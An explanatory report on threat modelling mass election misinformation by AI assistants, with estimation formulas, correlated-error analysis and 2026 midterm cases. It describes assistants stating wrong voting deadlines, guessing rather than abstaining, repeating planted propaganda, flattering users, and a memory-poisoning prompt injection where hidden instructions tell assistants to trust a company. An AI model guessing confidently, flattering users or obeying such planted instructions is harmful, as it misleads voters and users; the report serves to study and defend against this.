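# Threat modelling for mass misinformation by AI assistants

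## What it means for AI assistants to mislead a population

An AI assistant is a chatbot or AI search summary that answers a user's question in its own words. Examples are ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the AI summaries above Google's search results. ChatGPT alone had roughly 850 million weekly users in December 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). With that many users, a small fault in the answers can leave a great many people believing something false, even if nobody meant to deceive them. Threat modelling, a practice from computer security, means working out in advance what could go wrong, how, for whom, how badly, and what would stop it. The written account is called a threat model.

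The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 are a good example because researchers surveyed people's use of assistants and tested the assistants' answers for the same event. In one test, a tester asked Claude, Anthropic's assistant, when the election in Michigan's 4th congressional district was and how to vote. Claude gave deadlines for registering online and by mail that were later than the real ones, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The real deadline for both was 19 October, according to Rutgers University's *Michigan* page for student voters. A voter who trusted the answer and waited could have found the online form closed. Anthropic told NPR that some of the tests used its programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers replied that they had compared the interface with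 the website and found similar results.

### How an assistant produces an answer

An AI assistant is built on a large language model. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, which stores a great deal of information in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, call this parametric knowledge. Developers then train the model to answer questions, using example answers and rewards for good ones. The model writes by predicting the next most likely word, as Shao explains in *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025). When it gives a date, the likely one is often right. But States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) stresses that voter registration deadlines differ between states and change with every election, so a model trained mostly on older pages may fluently state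 the last cycle's deadline.

The operator, generally the company that runs the product, usually gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's first message. It might include today's date or tell the model to search the web whenever a question concerns an election. Every user of the product gets roughly the same system prompt. Researchers who test the model through a programming interface may leave it out, which is one reason their results can differ from what the public sees.

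In web retrieval, the assistant runs a search and adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input before the model writes its answer. ChatGPT can do this and link to its sources, and OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) also describes a partnership with Democracy Works, an organisation that supplies voting information, to display registration and polling details. Retrieval gives the model up-to-date information, but it makes the answer depend on whatever the search finds. Shao recalls that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

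Some assistants also store information from earlier conversations and use it to tailor replies. Marchal and colleagues describe current memory as limited and expect developers to extend it. An assistant with memory might use an address that a voter has since left, so that two people who type the same question get the rules of different states. Filters may then check the output, though Shao notes that they miss subtle errors. Someone who sees only the final text usually cannot tell which part of the system introduced a wrong date.

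### False answers, misleading answers, misled users, harmed users

Shao defines misinformation as content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the motive behind it. This definition suits assistants because they can give false answers without anyone intending it. However, it describes only the answers, and the concern here is their effect on people, since several steps lie between a wrong answer and a harm such as a lost vote.

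An answer is misleading if it would leave an ordinary reader with a false belief relevant to their question. A false answer that gets the postcode of a clerk's office wrong but links to the right map will mislead hardly anyone. A true answer can mislead by leaving something out. Suppose an assistant tells an unregistered Michigan voter, on 30 October, only that registration stays open until 8 p.m. on Election Day. The voter may then turn up without the proof of residency that the state requires in the final 14 days.

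NPR reported October test results from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good that counted inaccurate and misleading answers separately. On voting logistics, 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, but only 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error, and 10.9% had either a clear error or a misleading claim. So more than half of that 10.9% were misleading without containing a clear factual error.

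A misled user is a person who comes to hold a false belief, or holds one more firmly, because of an assistant's answers. Users who don't believe a false answer are not counted, and a user who is misled by the same wrong date three times counts once. Some users will check what they are told, which is easier when the assistant links to the state's election website, but the assistants in a study by the States United Democracy Center (2026) directed voters there less than half the time.

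A harmed user loses something as a result, such as their vote or a day's pay spent on a wasted trip. In Michigan, a voter who misses 19 October can still register in person, with proof of residency, until the polls close, and a voter who had already registered loses nothing. With other errors, the loss depends more on the voter's situation. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* describes Gemini giving Election Day as the last day to request a mail ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the true deadline. A voter who followed that answer would have asked for an ordinary mail ballot too late to use it, which matters little to someone who can go to a polling place instead but much more to someone who cannot. Chatbots can also err in the opposite direction, and in 2024 the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Warns Voters Against Relying on AI Chatbots*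 warned that people might give up if a chatbot wrongly told them that registration was over.

Counts of inaccurate answers, misleading answers, misled users and harmed users can differ widely for the same events. Suppose that 1,000 voters each ask one question about how to vote, and that the answers fail at the rates in NPR's report. About 139 answers are inaccurate and 59 could mislead. Suppose also, for illustration, that half of the people who get a misleading answer believe it, and that one in ten of those believers loses the vote as a result. About 30 users are then misled and 3 are harmed. A headline could accurately report either 139 inaccurate answers or 3 harmed users.

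### The estimate

Misled users are the most useful of these to estimate, because false answers overstate the effect on people and harm depends on local rules and on each voter's circumstances. The estimate is a product of a few quantities, less a correction:

**Misled users = N × a × [1 − (1 − e)^k] × u − baseline**

N is the population, and a is the share of it who ask an assistant about the matter. Together they give the exposure, which is the number of people who ask such a question or see its answer in the period. Each of them asks k questions. The error rate e is the share of answers that are false or misleading. The analyst has to state the definition used, since choosing 13.9% over 5.9% more than doubles the result. The uptake u is the share of people given a misleading answer who believe it or act on it. People mostly ask about things they do not know, so they are badly placed to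 spot a mistake, but it would be wrong to assume that u is 1.

The bracket, 1 − (1 − e)^k, converts the error rate per answer into the chance that a person who asks k questions gets at least one misleading answer. Each answer is misleading with probability e, so all k are sound with probability (1 − e)^k. In an invented example, a fifth of a population of one million ask three questions each, and 5% of answers are misleading. The bracket is then 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, so about 28,500 of the 200,000 askers get at least one misleading answer. If half of them believe it, about 14,300 people are misled.

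The baseline is the number of people who would have held the false belief without the assistant. If 4,000 of the askers would have got the matter wrong anyway, the net figure falls to about 10,300. Voters encounter plenty of false information during elections without an assistant's involvement. IBTimes UK's *FBI Calls 'Election Day Is Wednesday' Post a Typo* reports that on the eve of the vote, the FBI's office in New Haven, Connecticut, told its more than 23,000 followers on X that Election Day was Wednesday. Voters in Fulton County, Georgia, received false texts about polling-place changes, according to AP's *FACT FOCUS: False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting*.

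The subtraction must compare the same people and the same belief. The result can be negative, which would mean that assistants corrected more people than they misled. That is a real possibility, since AFP acknowledges that chatbots can help to debunk conspiracy theories, and Mengesha and colleagues insist that a full analysis weigh the harm AI causes against the harm it displaces. The net figure leaves out people who already held the false belief and now hold it more firmly, so an analyst who cares about them must count them separately.

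### Independent errors and common-cause failures

The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong answer doesn't make another more likely. If a user's three answers are always either all right or all wrong, the chance of getting a wrong one is 5%, not 14.3%, so the formula overstates the average number of people reached. Correlation between different users' errors doesn't change that average, but it does change how far the actual number can be from it.

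A fault shared by all users can mislead far more people at once than independent errors with the same average rate. If a million users ask one question each and each answer independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 10,000 people get a wrong answer, with a standard deviation of about 100 (the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99). Even a total of 11,000 is practically impossible. If the errors instead come from a single shared fault that has a 1% chance of occurring, either everyone gets the wrong answer or no one does. The average is still 10,000, but the worst case is a million people, a hundred times larger. A tester who checked when the fault was absent would record no errors.

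A fault that gives many users the same wrong answer at the same time is a common-cause failure. Real cases fall between fully independent and fully shared errors, and even a small correlation can make the number of users who get a wrong answer much more variable. For n users with error rate p and a correlation ρ between any two users' errors, the standard deviation of that number is √(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]). With a million users and a 1% error rate, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 100 to about 10,000, which is as large as the average.

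Errors are probably correlated among users of one assistant, because they share a model, a system prompt and a search index. Differences in wording and location reduce this correlation. For example, a wrong deadline for Michigan would not mislead voters in Ohio. Switching to a rival product may help less than users expect. In late October NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, asked several assistants about an unfounded allegation against a Senate candidate in Texas. AFP reports that Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated it. Microsoft said that little reliable information had existed at the time, and when AFP repeated the test after fact-checkers had debunked the claim, the tools cited the fact-checks. Two of the three products belong to Google, which weakens this as evidence of agreement across companies. The likely common cause was what the web contained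 at the time, rather than anything in the products themselves.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in a broader test of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, so improving models may not make their mistakes more varied.

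*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, all in versions since replaced by newer models. This correlation does not by itself show that the models share particular mistakes, because Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would correlate perfectly on that measure. Spiro also looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters and found none, though the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

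*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that how correlated models appear depends on what one assumes independence would look like, and on which models and questions one includes. This dispute matters less for a threat model, because users have received the same wrong answer whether the models' agreement is surprising or simply reflects a hard question.

### Writing the question down

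"Election misinformation from AI" is too vague to estimate because it doesn't specify whom to count or what counts as an event. Mengesha and colleagues propose a question template, SORT (Subject, Opportunity, Risk event, Timeframe), that requires researchers to specify both. Its questions take the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" They modelled it on PICO, which doctors use to frame clinical questions by patient or problem, intervention, comparison and outcome.

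Their main example is the number of conversations per calendar year in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the system encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. They estimated it by multiplying the number of users by the share who seek such support and by the share of bad responses, much as in the formula above. The number of bad conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. The total number of conversations seeking such support rose faster, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to a third. Both the count and the rate are needed to show that responses improved while the number of bad conversations grew. The figures assume that data from ChatGPT hold for other assistants, and confidence in them is rated medium under the framework, which also grades evidence and classifies trends.

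For the midterms, the population is US citizens eligible to vote who asked an AI assistant how, when or where to vote, or who saw its answer. The question in this form is how many of them came to hold, between 1 September and the close of polls on 3 November 2026, a false belief about how, when or where to vote because of the answers.

| Part | In the midterm question | What it fixes in the estimate |
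|---|---|---|
| Subject | US citizens eligible to vote in the midterms | N |
| Opportunity | Asked an AI assistant how, when or where to vote, or saw its answer | a and k |
| Risk event | Came to hold a false belief about voting that they would not otherwise have held | e, u and the baseline |
| Timeframe | 1 September to the close of polls on 3 November 2026 | The period for every count |

The wording leaves out false beliefs about candidates. Those need a separate question because a different number of people ask about candidates, and the answers fail at a different rate. Changing the Risk event to "did not vote because of the answer" would make this a question about harmed users, and an analyst would then need to know what voters in each state can still do after missing a deadline.

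## Listing the ways assistants could mislead many people at once

The number of voters an assistant misleads depends heavily on what went wrong. A model might give one user in fifty a made-up date, and a different one each time, while a bad line in a system prompt could reach every user within hours. This section lists five paths: invented facts, poor retrieval, planted sources, changes by the operator, and a model built to push a view. Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, is a sixth, but it develops within a single conversation and needs its own threat model.

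### Invented facts

Language models sometimes make specific, plausible and false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama also each gave a different wrong title for his doctoral dissertation.

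Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text, is part of the explanation. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Any model can be used to sort true statements from false ones by counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They prove that the model generates errors at a rate at least about twice the sorter's error rate on an even mix of true statements and random false ones. So where the sorter fails to separate true from false, the model will produce falsehoods, even if all its training text was accurate.

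Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are the hardest because a model can only get them right reliably by memorising them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage. A state's registration deadline appears on many pages, but the opening hours of one county's ballot drop-off point may appear on only one. If the theory carries over to elections, local details are riskier to ask about than statewide ones.

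After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against this because it gives no credit for abstention (declining to answer or admitting to not knowing). Suppose a test asks for a registration deadline, and the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing has an expected score of 0.3, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever there is any chance of being right, so developers who train a model to score well on such tests teach it to guess.

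They propose taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold that the test announces. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

**p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)**

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the preprint prints 2, but its formula gives 3). The 30% guess now has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8, and the model does better to abstain.

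Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. OpenAI's companion post, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), shows the effect with two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave almost three times as many false answers. A penalty of one point per error would reverse the order, with average scores of −0.51 for o4-mini and −0.04 for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

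The argument establishes what the grading rewards, but not how much of a deployed assistant's error rate comes from guessing. Some errors have other causes. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models also reproduce common human misconceptions, which they have learned rather than guessed. Web search helps, but Kalai and colleagues note that the same grading still rewards a guess whenever the search does not settle the question.

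When an assistant invents a fact, its wrong answers may differ each time, as the three birthdays did, so no single false belief spreads very far. Wrong answers can also converge. If most of the training text gives the last election's deadline, most users who get a wrong date will get that one. Answers probably also converge when an assistant confuses two people. AFP reports one such mix-up, in which Claude called Don Davis, a congressman from North Carolina, a former school superintendent, which is true of someone else. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, had asked Claude why voters should elect Davis. An auditor can easily tell the two patterns apart by asking the same question many times and counting the distinct wrong answers.

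### Poor retrieval

Old election pages stay online after the vote and look much like current ones, so a web search for 2026 deadlines can easily return those from 2024. AFP reports that the chatbots in Forum AI's study frequently cited poor sources such as Reddit threads.

The problem is worst in data voids, which are topics with little reliable text. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) credits the term to researchers at Microsoft. A search engine ranks whatever it has, so the top result on such a topic may be a forum post or a propaganda site. Sadeghi, who edits NewsGuard's coverage of AI and foreign influence, reports that chatbots handled well-documented events reliably. For example, nine of the ten that NewsGuard tested correctly blamed Russian forces for the massacre in Bucha, Ukraine. The chatbots did worse on obscure stories, and worse in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in other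 languages. For a US election, an audit that tests only English questions may therefore understate the error rate for voters who ask in Spanish.

AI can cheaply produce text to fill gaps in the available information. Sadeghi describes sites called the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post", which look like local newspapers but are Russian propaganda fronts produced partly with AI. In July 2024, NewsGuard tested ten leading models on stories from the operation behind such sites, and the models repeated the stories 31.75% of the time.

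A person checking a polling place would normally trust a state election office over an unknown website. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also favour reliable sources. The researchers asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told each model that a named news site gave a certain figure, often a false one, and asked again. In nearly 670,000 trials, whether the models shifted their answers more for reliable sites than for unreliable ones was close to chance. A site's popularity affected the answers about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models did no better, but simple instructions, such as asking the model to rate the source first, helped. The experiment did not test the search step, which may already favour good sites, and it covered models such as GPT-4.1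 and GPT-5 that newer ones have since replaced.

Recognising that a source is doubtful may not stop an assistant from acting on it either. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated tasks, models told to act on false notices did so in 27% to 99% of the cases where they had just rated the notice untrustworthy.

Results for complete products are more encouraging. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, and put the questions to six chatbots with web access in July 2026. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. AI summaries in search engines did worse, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk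 most of the stories they covered. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

NPR also compared the tools with ordinary search results. Chatbots left false stories entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of search links did, while AI summaries did so more often. On these questions, voters were probably better off using a chatbot than search links, and probably worse off reading only the AI summary. When Claude failed to debunk a story, its sources included state-aligned sites more often than when it succeeded. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

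### Planted sources

Someone can publish web pages for assistants to find, which researchers call LLM (large language model) grooming. The pages might enter a model's training data, or a search might return them when a user asks a question.

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. According to Sadeghi, it publishes tens of thousands of articles a week. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network only republishes content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It also cites a warning from the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network and reported that they repeated the claims about a third of the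 time.

A later audit in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), found a much lower rate. On 22 April 2025 its researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions each, in four separate runs from Manchester and four from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda site to support a false claim.

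Data voids probably explain those citations. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's report, five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites, and three concerned falsehoods that the mainstream press had widely debunked. NewsGuard's questions produced 14 of the Pravda citations, the obscure stories produced the other 20, and the widely debunked falsehoods produced none. If the network had influenced the models generally, its sites should have turned up across all three kinds of question. The researchers conclude that chatbots cited Pravda sites mainly because little else existed on the subject. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of questions and its grading rules, relying on obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation among those that repeated it. Sadeghi describes the chatbots as repeating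 the claims as fact, which conflicts with the last criticism.

Neither figure is a good estimate of the error rate for ordinary users. NewsGuard sells data that AI companies can use to filter out false claims, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The Harvard audit doesn't have that conflict, but it is small. It used 13 questions, each of which produced 32 answers, so all 21 bad answers could have come from one or two questions, and a different set of questions might have changed the 5% rate substantially. Both groups asked about falsehoods already in circulation, so their results measure how often an assistant fails when a user asks about one, which most users never will.

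The two explanations also overlap more than the dispute suggests. A planted page works best where nothing reliable competes with it, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) mentions earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids for this reason. Someone can also create a void by inventing a subject, since no one will have written about it before. In January 2025 Russian state media reported the death of a Danish F-16 instructor who did not exist, and Sadeghi shows chatbots from Meta and You.com repeating the story. A forecast needs to estimate how many people will ask about a subject before a reliable source covers it. That number is probably small for obscure stories about Ukraine.

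False claims in breaking news can mislead many people at once. On 20 October 2026 a video appeared on X in which a man falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of sexually assaulting him as a pupil. It drew more than 850,000 views in its first 24 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026). Researchers at Graphika, Alethea and Clemson University linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian disinformation operation. Mother Jones' *Putin is meddling in the midterms to help Trump* (2026) reports that the man was an impostor using the name of a real former pupil, who told a fact-checking site that Talarico had never abused him. Talarico had taught at the school, so a user who checked only the background would have found it accurate.

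The Google and Microsoft tools that repeated this allegation to NewsGuard were citing fact-checkers by the time AFP asked, so the failure probably lasted days at most, though those were the days when curiosity about the video was highest. The number of people who asked an assistant during that time is not public, and views of the video are a poor guide to it, since most viewers will not have asked anything. The allegation concerned a candidate, so it falls outside the midterm question on how to vote. But a false report that a polling place had closed could exploit the same delay before a correction on election morning, before the county posted a denial.

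Other planted material reaches an assistant through its memory of earlier conversations. In February 2026, Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?* described company web pages with buttons that offered to summarise the page with AI. Clicking one also passed the user's assistant a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft's security researchers found roughly 50 such instructions from 31 companies over 60 days, in links sent by email. All came from real businesses promoting themselves, including some in health and finance.

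Microsoft counted attempts, and the number of users affected is unknown. The technique worked better on some assistants than others, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. None of its examples is political, but an instruction to trust a partisan website would use the same mechanism. An election audit would almost certainly miss such an instruction, because auditors usually start with a fresh account and an empty memory.

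### Changes by the operator

An operator can change the answers across a whole product by editing its system prompt. This doesn't require retraining the model, so a change can take effect within minutes and be undone just as quickly. Two cases from 2025 involve Grok, the assistant built into X.

On 14 May 2025 Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Its maker, xAI (now SpaceXAI), said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt on X without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI said that an update to the software that supplies Grok's instructions had made Grok echo extremist posts by users, and that the update was live for 16 hours.

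Users noticed both faults quickly because the posts were public and grotesque. A system prompt that gave the wrong date for the end of early voting would attract much less attention, because each user would see one ordinary-looking answer in a private conversation and few would have reason to compare it with someone else's. The 16 hours are therefore a poor estimate of how long a less obvious error would last.

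*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) supports the idea that shared instructions produce shared errors. Ali looked for test questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together, and detected no such pattern within a single model when each answer was drawn independently. A pattern did appear when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or a few-shot prompt (worked examples placed before the question).

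Operators also replace or update the model itself, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much. A faulty model is harder to diagnose than a faulty prompt because no single line of text contains the mistake.

### A model built to push a view

A developer or a government could train or instruct an assistant to favour a party or a country, or to spread a particular falsehood. Such an assistant would give all its users the same slant for as long as its owner wished. Experiments in which researchers tell models to persuade people suggest that models have the ability to do this. There is little evidence that anyone has done it with a widely used assistant.

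The May 2025 Grok incident comes closest to deliberate steering, because xAI said that the new instruction directed a political response. But xAI called the change unauthorised and reversed it, and the crude result probably persuaded few people. DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, repeated the Chinese government's position when NewsGuard asked about Bucha. Deliberate training could explain this, but so could a filter added to satisfy Chinese law, or training data that included Chinese state media.

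A model trained on state media can pick up a slant that its developer never chose. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders to questions in Chinese than to the same questions in English. The researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom, and attribute it to governments' control over the text that models learn from. An auditor who saw only the answers could easily mistake the slant for the result of an instruction.

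"Uncensored AI", a chatbot that advertises unfiltered answers, is a more open example. DCNews' *Chatbotul care răspândește teorii ale conspirației despre Europa*, a Romanian article relaying reports by Euronews and NewsGuard, reports that the chatbot claimed fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. Three influencers with a combined 3.4 million followers on X shared screenshots of its claims. But even this chatbot's slant was inconsistent, and it sometimes gave a more balanced answer when Euronews repeated a question. The article does not give the number of people who use the chatbot directly. An estimate of what assistants tell their own users would not count people who saw the screenshots on X.

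I am reluctant to give this path more than a small probability for the midterms. It still belongs in the threat model because it could reach a very large number of people, and the operator, who normally catches faults, would not want to report this one.

### How faults line up

Most faults do no harm because something later in the process catches them. The psychologist James Reason compared the defences of hospitals and airlines to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. An accident happens when the holes line up. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao applies the image to AI with three slices: the training data, which have gaps and biases; the training process, which is opaque to outsiders; and gatekeeping (the filters and checks that come afterwards), which has trouble catching subtle errors. The user's own checking could count as a fourth slice.

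The image is useful for a threat model because it draws attention to whether the holes are independent. Suppose that web search, the model's own judgement and the output filter each fail on 10% of questions. If they fail independently, all three fail together on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of questions, or one in 1,000. If they all fail on the same 10%, they fail together on one in ten, which is a hundred times as often. An operator who measured each defence separately would record the same 10% failure rates in both cases.

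The Talarico video shows how one cause can weaken several defences at once. The models were trained before the video existed, so they had learned nothing about it. For a short time, a search would have found little reliable text. A filter for known falsehoods would have had no fact-check to match against, and a sceptical user searching the web would have found just as little. Another defence that relied on published fact-checks would have achieved little in those first hours. A rule to abstain on fresh allegations with only one source might have worked, because it needs no fact-check. An outdated registration deadline is a much easier problem, since the correct date is on an official website and any defence that checks the site can catch the error.

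Shao offers an analogy and does not measure how large the holes are. People outside the companies cannot easily measure them either, because they can test only the finished answer.

### When several companies' models fail together

Asking a second assistant protects voters only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Kim and colleagues, who found that models often share wrong answers, also found that this happens more often when models have the same developer, the same underlying architecture or a similar size. When two closely related Llama models from Meta were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But these shared features, together with accuracy, explained only 34% to 62% of the variation in agreement across three datasets, so choosing an assistant from another company removes some of the overlap, but how much remains is uncertain.

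*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a smaller study, compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. All four models answered six of the questions wrongly. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both tended to repeat it on further attempts, so asking the same model again would not have exposed the error. The sample is very small, and one comparison, based on 12 questions that both models got wrong, was not statistically significant. Flawed test questions could also explain some of the agreement.

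Multiple-choice tests can also mislead because models may prefer certain answer letters. Ali compared 24 models and found that this preference was the strongest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. The pattern depended mostly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, but it shows that two models can agree on a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to the subject. Such agreement may not carry over to a voter asking an assistant for a deadline, because that question has no lettered options.

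A good measure would combine how often two models fail on the same question with how often they then give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes such a measure. Each model answers every question five times, and the measure counts the pairs of answers, one from each model, that are both wrong and identical. It then adjusts for questions with one especially tempting wrong option, on which almost any two models would agree. The adjustment helps explain why models agree, but the raw count is enough for estimating how many users are misled or deciding whether a second assistant is a useful check.

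The Harvard audit offers a little evidence from real products answering open questions. Several chatbots supported false claims in response to the same questions. Its researchers took this as a sign of a shared gap in the available information, because different models would be unlikely to invent the same falsehood. No study here measures how often assistants from different companies give voters the same wrong deadline. Until one does, an analyst should try at least two assumptions, that rival assistants fail independently and that they fail together whenever the underlying sources are bad.

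### Comparing the paths

In an ordinary week, most errors in answers about how, when and where to vote probably come from invented or outdated facts and poor retrieval. The wrong deadlines for Michigan and Pennsylvania are examples, though it is unclear from the published accounts whether the model or the search caused them. Planted sources and operator changes are rarer, and matter more for the worst case than for the average.

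The table entries are judgements based on the cases above. Those cases are only the ones somebody noticed, so the durations are probably too short. Planted sources have two rows because false web pages and hidden memory instructions spread differently.

| Path | Reach | Same error for everyone? | Likely duration | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Anyone who asks about a poorly documented fact | Often not, unless one wrong answer dominates the training text | Months, until the developer updates the model or adds a reliable source | Auditors who repeat questions; users who check an official site |
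| Poor retrieval | People whose searches return the same bad pages, often in one state or language | Often, within that group | Days for breaking news; months or longer for neglected topics | Election officials and local auditors |
| Planted web pages | People who ask about the planted claim, possibly on several companies' products | Often | Days once fact-checks appear; longer for obscure claims | Fact-checkers and disinformation researchers |
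| Planted memory instructions | People who click a particular link | Only those with the same instruction in memory | Until the user deletes it or the operator blocks it | Security researchers; auditors with fresh accounts would miss it |
| Changes by the operator | Every user of the product | Yes, though the wording varies | Hours if the fault is glaring; weeks if it is subtle | Users, if it is glaring; otherwise the operator's own monitoring |
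| A model built to push a view | Every user of the product | The same slant, with some variation | As long as the owner wants | Auditors who compare products or languages; insiders |

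## Estimating how many people are exposed

A faulty answer can mislead only the people who ask for it or happen to see it, and they are far fewer than all AI users. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide, but a survey taken about two weeks before the midterms implies that only about 9 million US adults were using any chatbot to find out how to register, where to vote or how to vote by mail.

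An analyst can use company user counts, surveys and usage logs (records of conversations) to narrow down how many people were exposed. These sources measure different things, and none covers everyone who saw an answer. The conversions into millions below assume 270 million adults in the United States.

### Company user counts

In December 2026, Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. That figure covers the whole world and every use, from writing code to planning a holiday. In February, 44% of US adults said that they use ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). That is about 119 million people, so even if all of them used it every week, they would make up about a tenth of the weekly users.

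A company mostly counts accounts rather than people. Someone with one account for work and another for home may count twice, and a couple who share an account may count once. Adding up several companies' counts makes the double counting much worse. Pew Research Center asked about seven chatbots, and the shares of adults who use each one add up to 116%, though only 49% use any chatbot. The average chatbot user therefore uses more than two.

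Companies also change what they count. In June OpenAI was still reporting monthly users, a larger group than weekly users at any given time. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November but didn't separate consumers from businesses. One business customer could represent one person or thousands.

Query counts are even harder to convert into numbers of people. OpenAI claims that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five on Google. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that OpenAI counts each question that triggers a web search, rather than each conversation, and has not said which Google figure it used. An older Ahrefs estimate, based on mid-2025 data, was 12%.

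User counts are most useful for tracking growth. OpenAI reported over 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026 and 1.2 billion by the autumn, according to a timeline in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). A survey from February therefore probably understates use in November.

### Surveys

Surveys can estimate how many people use chatbots for a particular subject. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 and found that 49% use chatbots, 42% use them to search for information, 20% to get medical advice and 13% to get news. The margin of error was 1.6 percentage points.

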